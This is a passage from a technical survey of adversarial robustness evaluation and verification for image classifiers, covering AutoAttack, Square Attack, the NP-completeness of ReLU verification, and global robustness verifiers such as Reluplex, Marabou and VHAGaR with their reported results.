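- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks fail on some inputs even with no limit on the perturbation.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger ε doesn't make the attack more successful.

They warned that these signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued that a defence can mask its gradients and still pass.

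A more demanding test is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs for a particular defence after studying how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reported that few defences had withstood such attacks and that other researchers had quickly refuted most papers proposing new defences.

### AutoAttack and Square Attack

Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill, and the results depend on who does it. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks with fixed settings into one standard test, AutoAttack. A defence fails on an input if any of the four attacks finds an adversarial example for it.

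Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss based on the ratio

−(s_y − highest other score) / (s₍₁₎ − s₍₃₎),

where s_y is the score of the correct class and s₍₁₎ and s₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged, which prevents the softmax problem described above. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the loss, which aims at one wrong label at a time, and tries nine labels.

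The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 networks attacked using cross-entropy loss, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best version of fixed-step PGD and 54.00% under Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size. Switching Auto-PGD to the untargeted ratio loss lowered average accuracy to 48.53%.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so the examples it returns lie on or very near the border. The fourth is Square Attack, a black-box method that uses only the network's scores and no gradients. For L-infinity perturbations of an image, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe it as follows:

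1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour value in a stripe raised or lowered by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, randomly choose whether to raise or lower the values in the square. After clipping, they are ε above or below the original.
3. Run the network. Keep the change if it reduces the correct class's lead over the other classes, and discard it otherwise.
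4. Repeat with squares that become smaller over time, until the label changes or the budget runs out.

Each attempt takes one forward pass. On three ordinary ImageNet classifiers with ε = 0.05, the attack failed on at most 0.3% of the images the network classified correctly. When it succeeded, it needed an average of 197 passes for one network, 73 for another and 31 for a variant of VGG-16. The median for the VGG-16 variant was one pass, so the random stripes alone were usually enough to change the label.

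The four attacks fail on different networks. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the attack using cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 89.48%, while the one using the targeted ratio loss reduced it to zero. On another, whose output jumps abruptly, FAB found no adversarial inputs, but Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components and measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight.

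AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. For the defence with the abrupt jumps, its four attacks together reduced accuracy to 18.50%. Square Attack with twice as many passes and 10 restarts reduced it to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. The researchers recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. It cannot replace an adaptive attack because its settings are the same for every network.

### Accuracy under attack

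Papers usually report accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the attack finds no adversarial example. This is an upper bound on the share that the network classifies correctly and robustly, because the attack may miss some adversarial examples. A stronger attack may find them and lower the figure.

In Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, even the best defences were much less accurate under attack than on unperturbed images. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, the most robust network they tested had 89.69% accuracy on unperturbed images and 59.53% under AutoAttack. Their ImageNet network had 63.4% on unperturbed images and 27.6% under AutoAttack with ε = 4/255 in the same norm.

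RobustBench, a public benchmark, collects such results in a leaderboard. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it covered more than 120 defences and listed each one's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack had achieved against it. The second figure is the better estimate whenever it is lower. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses AutoAttack, on 1,024 validation images per network, and calls it a popular benchmark.

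Occasionally a proof shows that an attack's upper bound on robust accuracy is close to the true value. For one MNIST network with ε = 0.3, accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96% and certified accuracy was 93.32%, so only 64 of the 10,000 test images were neither successfully attacked nor certified. The network's designers had trained it to be easy to verify, and the gap is usually much larger.

When the gap is large, accuracy under attack may not rank networks correctly. Mu and Lim point out that this accuracy depends on the attack, which may not be independent of the network. Adversarial training, for example, prepares a network for one particular kind of attack. Network X can then score higher than network Y just because X's adversarial examples are harder for that attack to find.

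### Attacking before proving

The amount of computation an attack needs is known in advance. Each iteration of Auto-PGD takes one forward and one backward pass, and AutoAttack runs it 10 times for 100 iterations each, or 1,000 passes of each kind. FAB adds 900 iterations and Square Attack up to 5,000 forward passes. For the MNIST network with 575,000 weights and biases, a forward pass takes about 575,000 multiplications. A run of 100 PGD iterations therefore takes roughly 115 million multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a second.

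How long a proof takes is much harder to predict. Deciding local robustness exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Splitting on 20 unstable neurons can produce more than a million cases. The winning tool of VNN-COMP 2026 sometimes could not resolve a query within 1,000 seconds.

Many verifiers run an attack first, because time spent computing bounds may be wasted if the network isn't robust at the point in question. If an attack takes one second and the verifier would otherwise spend 1,000 seconds on each query, running the attack first saves time overall when it succeeds on more than one query in 1,000. The attack cannot make the verifier unsound, because any adversarial example it finds is easy to check.

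*Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that can speed up verification. It splits each local robustness query into one claim per wrong label. For an image of a 3, there are nine such claims, for example that no nearby input gets the label 8. One false claim is enough to refute robustness, so the method starts with the claim most likely to be false. That claim is not always the one about the wrong label with the highest score at the original input, so the method estimates the order from bounds over the whole region around that input.

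Guo and colleagues added this ordering to four existing verifiers and measured speed-ups of up to 218 times. The ordering affects neither soundness nor completeness, because each verifier still checks the same claims. But it saves time only when the network is not robust at the point, because otherwise the verifier has to prove all nine claims in any case.

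## Why a global proof costs more than a local one

Splitting on unstable neurons usually takes more computation than any other part of a proof. A global proof has more of these neurons because it covers a larger region and has to follow two runs of the network instead of one. Covering the input space with many local proofs is feasible with five input dimensions but not with 784. The NP-completeness of verification, which researchers often mention, applies to local proofs as well, so it doesn't explain the difference.

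### Verification is NP-complete

A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is easy to check. It is also NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that finding a counterexample to a claim about a ReLU network is NP-complete.

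Their argument turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a verification query. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. The construction has three parts:

1. Give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. To negate a variable x, compute 1 − x.
2. For a clause with values q₁, q₂ and q₃, compute y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)). This is 1 if at least one of the values is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
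3. Add up the results for all the clauses. The sum equals the number of clauses exactly when the input satisfies every clause.

A verifier that could quickly decide whether any input reaches that sum would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The construction has to exclude inputs between 0 and 1. If every input is ½, the values in each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as satisfied whatever the formula. Katz and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + a) to be at most a, for some small a. But this holds for every x from 0 to 1, including ½, where both terms are zero. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) reported flaws in the proof and repaired its treatment of real-valued inputs. Requiring ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) to equal ½ works, because the left side is |x − ½|, which equals ½ only at 0 and 1.

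The same paper showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with just one layer. A counterexample can be checked quickly only if it is short, and a later version of the paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proved that a short one exists whenever there is any.

Local robustness is just as hard to prove in the worst case. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) builds a network with one hidden layer from any 3-SAT formula with m clauses. Over all inputs between 0 and 1, the network's largest output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. When every input is ½, the output is −m/6. Let the label be A if the output exceeds (m − ½)/3, and B otherwise. The centre point has label B, and an input with label A exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Deciding local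 robustness at the centre with ε = ½ in the L-infinity norm therefore solves 3-SAT. Rescaling the first layer fits the same problem into a box of any size, so a small ε doesn't make the worst case easier.

A global query is not in a harder complexity class than a local one, because two copies of a network side by side form one larger network, and a bound on how much the scores change is an ordinary query about that network.

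NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a trained network may look nothing like one built to encode a formula. If the hard cases depended on exact weights, a little random noise might make them easy. Soltanalian added noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to every weight and bias, and proved that no sound and complete verifier is fast on average over the noise for every starting network, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP.

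Soltanalian's proof uses formulas that either have a solution or leave at least a tenth of their clauses unsatisfied under every assignment. The largest outputs in the two cases differ by at least m/30. The effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but it is almost always too small to close this gap. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every network, but Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

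### How many cases a verifier may have to check

A network with n ReLU neurons has 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons. Once a verifier fixes the pattern, it has a linear problem, which it can solve quickly, but in the worst case it has to solve all 2ⁿ of them. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ linear problems.

Many of these patterns never occur, especially in networks with few inputs. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, each neuron switches state along a straight line. A hundred lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 pieces, so at most 5,051 of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) patterns occur. More generally, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound on the number of patterns that occur. It grows like n^(hd), where h is the number of hidden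 layers, n the largest number of neurons in any of them and d the number of inputs. For an ACAS Xu network, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five inputs, this is roughly 10⁵¹.

That is still far too many to list. Froese and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, listing all the pieces is essentially the best possible method. This result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

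On real networks, verifiers usually need far fewer cases. For example, Katz and colleagues checked whether the "clear of conflict" score stays below a fixed value when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Their verifier proved this for 41 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs averaged about 37,000 splits each. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons settled the state of all the others. Each proof follows only one run of the network and covers an input region much smaller than the whole domain.

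### Larger regions leave more neurons unstable

Consider a neuron in the first hidden layer and a box that extends a distance r from its centre in each coordinate. If the neuron's input is z at the centre, it ranges over the box from

z − r · Σ|wⱼ| to z + r · Σ|wⱼ|,

where the sum runs over the weights of all the coordinates that may vary. The neuron is unstable if zero lies strictly between these two values. The range grows both with r and with the number of coordinates that may vary.

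Suppose a neuron has 784 weights of size 0.05. In a box with r = 0.01, its input varies by about 0.4 in each direction. Over the whole cube of possible images, r is 0.5 and the input varies by almost 20. Neurons in later layers receive values that already vary more, so the effect can build up from layer to layer.

In the small network, the second neuron is unstable over the region within 0.1 of a given point only if the point's two coordinates differ by less than 0.2, which is true of 36% of the square.

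Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, measured this effect on queries that compare two runs. They varied the share of input dimensions that could change, using 45 queries for each setting:

| Share of input dimensions perturbed | Average number of unstable neurons, out of 2,068 | Queries settled by their splitting method |
|---|---|---|
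| 12.5% | 17.2 | 41 |
| 25% | 36.0 | 40 |
| 50% | 83.4 | 35 |
| 100% | 406.2 | 24 |

The total of 2,068 neurons counts two copies of a 1,034-neuron network. Splitting on 17 neurons gives at most about 130,000 cases, but splitting on 406 gives up to about 10¹²². The counts of unstable neurons come from approximate bounds, so some of the neurons counted may be stable.

Even the proofs in the last row cover far less than the whole input space. For the MNIST queries, Fukuda and colleagues used boxes that extended between 2/256 and 12/256 from a chosen image in each coordinate. They call the property global robustness because both inputs can vary, but each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one image.

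Proof times also rise steeply with the size of the region. Katz and colleagues verified local robustness at several points for one ACAS Xu network. At one of these points, a proof took 6 seconds for ε = 0.01, 1,331 seconds for ε = 0.05 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for ε = 0.1. At another, the time rose from 1 second to 863 seconds over the same range.

The number of unstable neurons depends on the network as well as the region. Fukuda and colleagues found many more in their CIFAR-10 network than in their MNIST and traffic-sign networks, although the three had similar structures. The formula above shows how training could leave fewer neurons unstable. Smaller weights narrow a neuron's range, and moving z further from zero makes the range less likely to include zero.

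Making neurons stable works better for local proofs than for global ones. Every neuron could be stable around a single image without making the network useless. If every neuron were stable over the whole domain, the network would compute a single linear function and have no advantage over a linear classifier. A useful network therefore needs some globally unstable neurons, though it may not need many.

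### Two runs instead of one

In a global property, both inputs can vary, so the follow-up work by Katz and colleagues encodes two copies of the network and requires the two inputs to be within ε of each other. This doubles the number of neurons, which squares the worst-case number of patterns from 2ⁿ to 2²ⁿ. With 20 unstable neurons in each copy, about a million patterns become about a trillion.

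A verifier published in 2017 could prove local robustness for networks with several hundred neurons, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. Its developers mainly blamed the larger domain, which left fewer neurons stable, and to a lesser degree the need for a second copy of the network.

The small network shows how the cases multiply. Take inputs x and y within 0.1 of each other in the L-infinity norm. One run has two cases, depending on whether the second neuron is active. Two runs have four:

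- If the neuron is active in both runs, the outputs differ by 2·|x1 − y1|, which is at most 0.2.
- If it is inactive in both, they differ by at most |x1 − y1| + |x2 − y2|, which is again at most 0.2.
- If it is active only for x, then f(x) − f(y) is at most 2(x1 − y1), and f(y) − f(x) is at most (y1 − x1) + (y2 − x2). Neither exceeds 0.2.
- If it is active only for y, the same argument works with x and y exchanged.

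Checking the four cases confirms the worst case of 0.2, but the number of cases grows too quickly for this method to work on large networks. The alternative is a relaxation, which gives a very poor result when applied to each run separately.

A common relaxation uses zonotopes. A zonotope describes each value in the network as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each of which lies between −1 and 1. For the unit square, the inputs are

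x1 = 0.5 + 0.5a and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5b.

The first neuron is always active, so its value is 1 + 0.5a + 0.5b. The input to the second is 0.5a − 0.5b. Up to this point the calculation is exact. The second neuron is unstable, so Athavale and colleagues replace its output by 0.5 + 0.25a − 0.25b + 0.5c, where the new unknown c allows for the error. Adding the two neurons gives

f = 1.5 + 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5c,

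which lies between 0 and 3.

If a verifier bounds the output this way separately for x and y, it shows only that both outputs lie in [0, 3]. That allows a difference of 3, which is 15 times the true maximum of 0.2. Even the exact range, [0, 2], allows a difference of 2, because the separate calculations don't use the fact that x and y are close together.

Using the same unknowns for both inputs solves only part of the problem. Athavale and colleagues give an example in which the two runs receive the same input, so their outputs are equal. But each run still has its own error term, so subtracting one output from the other leaves 0.5c − 0.5c′, which can be anything from −1 to 1. Methods that track the difference between the runs through every layer avoid much of this imprecision.

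A verifier can also bound how far a score can move without a second copy of the network, by finding the steepest slope in a single run. In the small network, the entries of the gradient add up to 2 on both pieces, which gives the same bound of 0.2. However, the steepest slope is the Lipschitz constant, which Froese and colleagues prove is NP-hard to compute exactly, even for networks with one hidden layer.

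### Covering the space with local proofs

If local proofs are cheaper, one might try to cover the whole domain with them. A box that extends 0.1 in each direction from its centre is 0.2 wide, so five of them cover the interval from 0 to 1. Covering the cube of possible MNIST images therefore takes

5⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁵⁴⁸ boxes.

Covering the cube takes at least 5⁷⁸⁴ boxes, because each box fills only 1/5⁷⁸⁴ of the cube's volume. A computer that had completed a trillion proofs per second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁰ boxes. Faster verifiers don't reduce the number of boxes needed, and halving ε multiplies it by 2⁷⁸⁴.

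An ACAS Xu network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. If each is scaled to a range of width 1, the same calculation gives 5⁵ = 3,125 boxes. Even if every box took as long as the four-hour proof above, one machine would finish in about 17 months, and 100 machines in less than a week. Halving ε would multiply the number of boxes by only 32, and a verifier can save work by using larger boxes wherever the proof is easy.

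Besides covering the whole space, a global proof by this method needs a property that allows for borders between labels. In the small network, the border passes through five of the 25 boxes that cover the square, so each of those five contains points with different labels.

Two nearby inputs can also fall into different boxes. Katz and colleagues suggested dividing a global domain into parts and checking them in parallel. To prove the global property this way, each check has to cover its own part and everything within ε of it. If each box extends 0.1 from its centre and ε = 0.1, each proof must cover a region that extends 0.2 from the centre, which makes the proof slower.

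Some global proofs in 784 dimensions take little computation, even though the number of boxes rules out this method. In a linear classifier, for example, a perturbation of size ε in the L-infinity norm changes a score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. This bound holds for every input, and computing it takes one pass through 784 numbers.

### What is proved and what is observed

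The worst-case results are theorems that assume standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP, and they apply to both local and global verification. The covering calculation doesn't depend on any conjecture, and neither does the fact that enlarging a region can never make an unstable neuron stable. But no theorem shows that a global proof for a given trained network must take much longer than a local one.

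The evidence that global robustness is harder to prove than local robustness comes from experiments that measure the number of unstable neurons, the proof times and the sizes of the networks that verifiers can handle. Better methods can raise the size limit. According to Athavale and colleagues, the best earlier verifier for confidence-based global robustness could handle 15 ReLU neurons, and their own handles 500.

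## Global proofs by exhaustive search

A solver can prove a global property by searching for a pair of inputs that violates it. If the search accounts for every case and finds no such pair, the property holds.

### Encoding a pair of inputs

For the bound on score changes, the solver receives three groups of constraints:

1. Two copies of the network with identical weights, one running on x and the other on y.
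2. A link between the inputs. In the L-infinity norm, this is −ε ≤ xᵢ − yᵢ ≤ ε for every coordinate, with x and y both in the domain.
3. A violation, meaning that at least one label's score differs by β or more between the copies.

A network with k labels can violate the bound in 2k ways, since any of the k scores can be higher for x or higher for y. Each way is a linear constraint, and the solver can check them one at a time or on separate machines.

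In the small network with ε = 0.1 and β = 0.15, the solver could return the inputs (0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0), whose outputs, 1 and 1.2, differ by more than β. With β = 0.25 no such pair exists, as the four cases in the previous section prove.

Reluplex, a solver that Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to avoid most of the case splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Each neuron gets two variables, one for the ReLU's input and one for its output, and at first the solver ignores the connection between them. It finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, then checks for neurons whose two values don't match, such as an input of −1 with an output of 0.5. It corrects one of the two values to match the other and continues. The solver splits on a neuron only after correcting it five times. It also keeps tightening the bounds on each variable,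 which often determines a neuron's state without a split.

Reluplex found a solution to each of eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks in at most 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, quickly solved the three it could handle without splitting and timed out after four hours on the other five.

Global robustness was much harder for Reluplex than local robustness:

| Property | Network size | Time per query |
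|---|---|---|
| The label stays the same near one point | 300 neurons | 1 second to 4 hours |
| The scores change by less than β near one point (ε = 0.018) | 300 neurons | 5 seconds to 10.6 hours |
| The scores change by less than β between any two nearby inputs | A few dozen neurons | Not given |

The last two rows come from the follow-up paper, where Katz and colleagues also ran the local queries on five machines. This cut the longest query from 10.6 hours to 2.5. They suggested starting with the parts of the domain where the output changes most steeply, because the solver can stop at the first violation.

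These proofs also depend on the accuracy of the solver's arithmetic. Reluplex computes in double precision and rebuilds its equations when the accumulated rounding error exceeds 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding them increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness.

### Using verifiers built for single runs

Most verifiers accept only claims about one run of one network. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, show how to turn a claim about several runs (a hyperproperty) into a claim of this kind. They build a larger network out of three parts:

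- An input network generates the inputs to compare.
- Copies of the original network process one input each.
- An output network computes a single number, which is negative exactly when the results violate the property.

Boetius and Leue construct the first and last parts by hand from ordinary network operations, rather than training them, so that these parts represent the property exactly. A verifier then only has to prove that the final number is never negative.

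For the small network with ε = 0.1, the larger network takes four inputs: x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two changes, t1 and t2, each between −0.1 and 0.1. The input network passes on x and computes y by adding the changes to x and clipping the result to the unit square. The output network computes β − |f(x) − f(y)|. ReLUs can compute both the clipping and the absolute value, because clipping z to the range from 0 to 1 is ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), and |z| is ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The larger network has 10 ReLUs, compared with two in the original.

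The method also covers properties that combine conditions with "and" and "or". For example, the margin property requires that x has a margin below δ or that y keeps the label. Each condition becomes a number that is non-negative when the condition holds, and the output network takes the larger of the two numbers. Monotonicity, Lipschitz bounds and some fairness properties can be written in the same form.

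The drawback is the extra neurons. For a 784-pixel image, the clipping alone adds 1,568 ReLUs, and all of them are unstable when the domain is the whole cube of possible images. At ε = 0.1, the usual relaxation of one of these ReLUs can be off by about 0.09, almost as much as the perturbation. A solver that accepts linear constraints between x and y doesn't need these ReLUs.

Boetius and Leue report no experiments. They suggest α,β-CROWN as a promising verifier for their method because it accepts networks of arbitrary structure. With the method, researchers can compare such general verifiers with specialised ones, but it doesn't reduce the number of unstable neurons in the two copies of the network.

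### Encoding confidence

A softmax confidence threshold is harder to encode than a margin because softmax contains exponentials, which a solver for linear constraints and ReLUs cannot represent. The 2024 verifier by Athavale and colleagues therefore approximates softmax. It runs on Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and its developers tested it only on networks with up to about 15 ReLU neurons.

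Let s be the top score and L the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the other scores. The exact confidence is then

1 / (1 + exp(L − s)).

With k classes, L lies between the highest other score and that score plus ln(k − 1). Replacing L by the highest other score turns s − L into the margin, which ReLUs can compute. The approximate confidence is never below the true one, and it exceeds it by at most

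(√(k − 1) − 1) / (√(k − 1) + 1).

The approximation is exact for two classes, but it can overestimate confidence by up to 0.17 for three classes and 0.5 for ten. With ten classes, the worst case is a top score about 1.1 above nine tied scores, where the true confidence is 0.25 and the approximation gives 0.75.

The verifier remains sound despite the approximation error. Every input whose true confidence exceeds τ also has an approximate confidence above τ, so a proof covers all the inputs it should. It also covers others, which makes the claim stronger than necessary and sometimes false when the original claim is true. A counterexample may therefore involve an input whose true confidence doesn't exceed τ, so someone has to check it against the exact softmax.

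### Searching for the largest vulnerable margin

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen built a verifier, VHAGaR, to find the smallest δ for which their margin property holds. VHAGaR searches directly for the largest margin of any input that a perturbation can push out of its class, instead of checking values of δ one by one.

VHAGaR states the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a neuron's input v lies between l and u, where l is negative and u positive. Its output z must satisfy

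z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ u·a and z ≤ v − l·(1 − a),

where a is either 0 or 1. If a = 1, the constraints force z = v and the neuron is active. If a = 0, they force z = 0. The program contains these constraints for both copies of the network, so each neuron has two binary variables.

To get an upper bound, the solver (Gurobi again) lets every a take any value between 0 and 1. The four constraints then become the relaxation from the first section. If the bound is too loose, the solver picks a binary variable, sets it to 0 in one case and 1 in the other, and bounds each case separately, a method called branch and bound. Any valid pair of inputs the solver finds gives a lower bound.

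The small network shows how this works for label A with ε = 0.1. The relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.7 on the largest vulnerable margin. The pair (0.55, 0.2) and (0.45, 0.2) gives a lower bound of 0.1. If the search stopped here, it would still have established the following:

- Every input with label A and a margin above 0.7 keeps its label.
- The property fails for every δ up to 0.1, because an input with a margin of 0.1 can lose its label.
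- For δ between 0.1 and 0.7, the question is open.

The solver can finish after one split, on the second neuron in x's copy, without splitting on that neuron in y's copy. If the neuron is active for x, then f(x) = 2·x1. When y has label B, y1 is at most 0.5, so x1 is at most 0.6 and the margin is at most 0.2. If the neuron is inactive, then f(x) = x1 + x2, which can exceed y1 + y2 by at most 0.2, so the margin is also at most 0.2. The pair x = (0.6, 0) and y = (0.5, 0) attains this value.

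### Linking the two copies

VHAGaR reduces the number of cases by working out how corresponding neurons in the two copies are related.

Some relations follow from the perturbation. Suppose it blackens one pixel. Any first-layer neuron that doesn't receive that pixel has the same value in both copies, so its two binary variables are equal. A neuron that receives the pixel with a positive weight cannot have a higher value in the perturbed copy. It therefore cannot be inactive for the original image and active for the perturbed one, which rules out one of the four combinations. VHAGaR extends these relations to later layers where the signs of the weights allow it. In Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's worked example, with six neurons per copy, this removes three of the 12 binary variables.

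Where this doesn't work, VHAGaR solves smaller optimisation problems to see whether a neuron's value in one copy can ever exceed its value in the other. It does this only for corresponding neurons, since checking every pair would take too long.

An L-infinity perturbation gives the solver much less information about how the two copies are related. Every pixel can increase or decrease independently, so no pixel is certain to be equal or lower in the second copy.

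### Attacking unknown inputs

An ordinary attack starts from a given image, but here nobody knows which image has the largest vulnerable margin. VHAGaR therefore changes both the image and its perturbation. Its attack works as follows:

1. Take a dataset, add the same number of random images and sort those in the chosen class by margin.
2. Select up to 10,000 images that cover the whole range of margins.
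3. Use projected gradient descent to change all the images and their perturbations at once. The loss rewards a large margin for each image and the wrong label for its perturbed copy.
4. Keep the successful image with the largest margin.

The two goals conflict, since images with large margins are harder to push across the border. VHAGaR adjusts the relative weight of the goals using the sizes of their gradients, and it stops rewarding the wrong label once the perturbed copy has crossed the border. The wide range of starting margins makes it more likely that some images start close to the unknown answer.

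The margin found becomes a lower bound, so the solver can discard any case that cannot exceed it. VHAGaR also gives the solver a starting guess, made up of the states of neurons that have the same state in more than 95% of the successful images. A bad guess can slow the solver down but doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

Across six experiments, VHAGaR was on average 78.6 times as fast as the basic encoding without relations or attack. The speed-up was at least 200-fold in the two experiments that blackened or altered a small square, and between 2-fold and 5-fold in the four that changed the brightness or shifted the image. None of the six used an L-infinity perturbation. Removing only the attack made VHAGaR 1.7 times slower.

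### Results for L-infinity perturbations

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested these networks:

| Dataset | Layers | Neurons | Largest possible margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 fully connected | 20 | 45 |
| MNIST (adversarially trained) | 3 fully connected | 100 | 3.3 |
| MNIST | 2 convolutional (stride 3), 2 fully connected | 550 | 38.6 |
| MNIST | 2 convolutional (stride 1), 2 fully connected | 2,077 | 147 |
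| Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) | 2 convolutional (stride 3), 2 fully connected | 550 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 convolutional (stride 3), 2 fully connected | 664 | 54.3 |

In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from only a small part of the previous layer, and a larger stride means fewer neurons. The largest network is far bigger than those in the 2024 confidence-based evaluation. Athavale and colleagues were referring to confidence-based verifiers when they wrote in 2026 that global verifiers could handle tens of neurons at most.

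The solver had three hours for each pair of an original class and a wrong class, and a ten-class network has 90 such pairs. The next table gives averages over these pairs, and all margins are percentages of the largest possible margin. The last column shows the highest margin of any image in the dataset.

| Network | ε | Lower and upper bound | Minutes | Highest margin in dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
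| MNIST, 100 neurons | 0.05 | 57% and 58% | 3.9 | 73% |
| MNIST, 100 neurons | 0.1 | 80% and 81% | 0.4 | 73% |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | 0.05 | 23% and 44% | 180 | 30% |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | 0.1 | 49% and 59% | 166 | 30% |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | 0.05 | 25% and 25% | 4.9 | 42% |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | 0.1 | 49% and 50% | 2.4 | 42% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 550 neurons | 0.05 | 30% and 59% | 178 | 46% |

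The solver did much better on the MNIST network with 2,077 neurons than on the one with 550, so size alone doesn't predict difficulty well. A larger ε also made the search faster, whereas it usually slows down local proofs. The first copy of the network already covers every possible image, whatever the value of ε.

A guarantee is useful for real images only if some of them have margins above the upper bound. Their margins were above it on average in only two of the seven rows, the 100-neuron and 2,077-neuron MNIST networks at ε = 0.05. For the 550-neuron MNIST network at ε = 0.1, more computing time wouldn't help, because even the lower bound of 49% is well above the 30% that dataset images reach. Those images may still be robust, but this property cannot show it.

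At ε = 0.5, the bounds rose to 98% or 99% on the two MNIST networks tested. A perturbation of that size can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so hardly any guarantee is possible. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen give no L-infinity results for CIFAR-10.

### Results for other perturbations

VHAGaR usually found nearly exact answers within minutes when the perturbation changed only a small part of the image. Each cell below gives the lower and upper bound and the average time in minutes.

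| Perturbation | MNIST, 550 neurons | MNIST, 2,077 neurons | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacken a 5 × 5 square near the centre | 20–20% (0.4) | 18–19% (2.4) | 13–13% (4.2) | 16–25% (46) |
| Change a patch of up to 9 × 9 pixels near the centre in any way | 36–36% (0.5) | 61–61% (0.7) | 52–53% (12.5) | 51–62% (63) |
| Brighten the image by up to 0.1 | 15–22% (180) | 9–13% (88) | 17–52% (118) | Not given |
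| Rotate the image by 1° | 71–74% (1.4) | 59–61% (2.1) | 80–81% (5) | Not given |

Brightening has only one free parameter, yet it left a gap of 35 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST. The patch has up to 81 and left a gap of one point on the same network, so the number of free parameters doesn't explain the differences. A patch leaves most pixels unchanged, so many neurons have the same values in both copies of the network, whereas brightening changes nearly every pixel.

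The bounds for rotation are surprisingly high, given that people would barely notice a rotation of 1°. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also found a bound of 99% for shifting an image by one to three pixels in each direction on the 2,077-neuron network. A likely reason for these high bounds is that the property covers images of static. Shifting a photograph by a pixel changes most values only slightly, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but shifting static can change every value completely.

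The bounds for particular pairs of classes can still help a designer. A 5 × 5 black square near the centre of the image cannot make the 550-neuron MNIST network mistake a 5 for a 4 if the margin is above 2, but ruling out mistaking a 5 for a 0 requires a margin above 13. Running the patch search on each part of the image also showed that the network was most vulnerable to patches near the centre, where the digit is.

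### The comparison with Marabou

Marabou returns yes or no for a given δ, so Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen added a binary search to make it produce bounds. They report that the average gap between the bounds under the three-hour limit was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, and that VHAGaR was 130.6 times as fast.

The paper doesn't state the unit of the gap. VHAGaR's gaps in the main tables average about 3 percentage points, or about 1.8 in raw scores, so the published figure is probably in raw scores. A raw-score gap of 1.9 is more than half the largest possible margin of the 100-neuron network but about 1% of that of the 2,077-neuron network.

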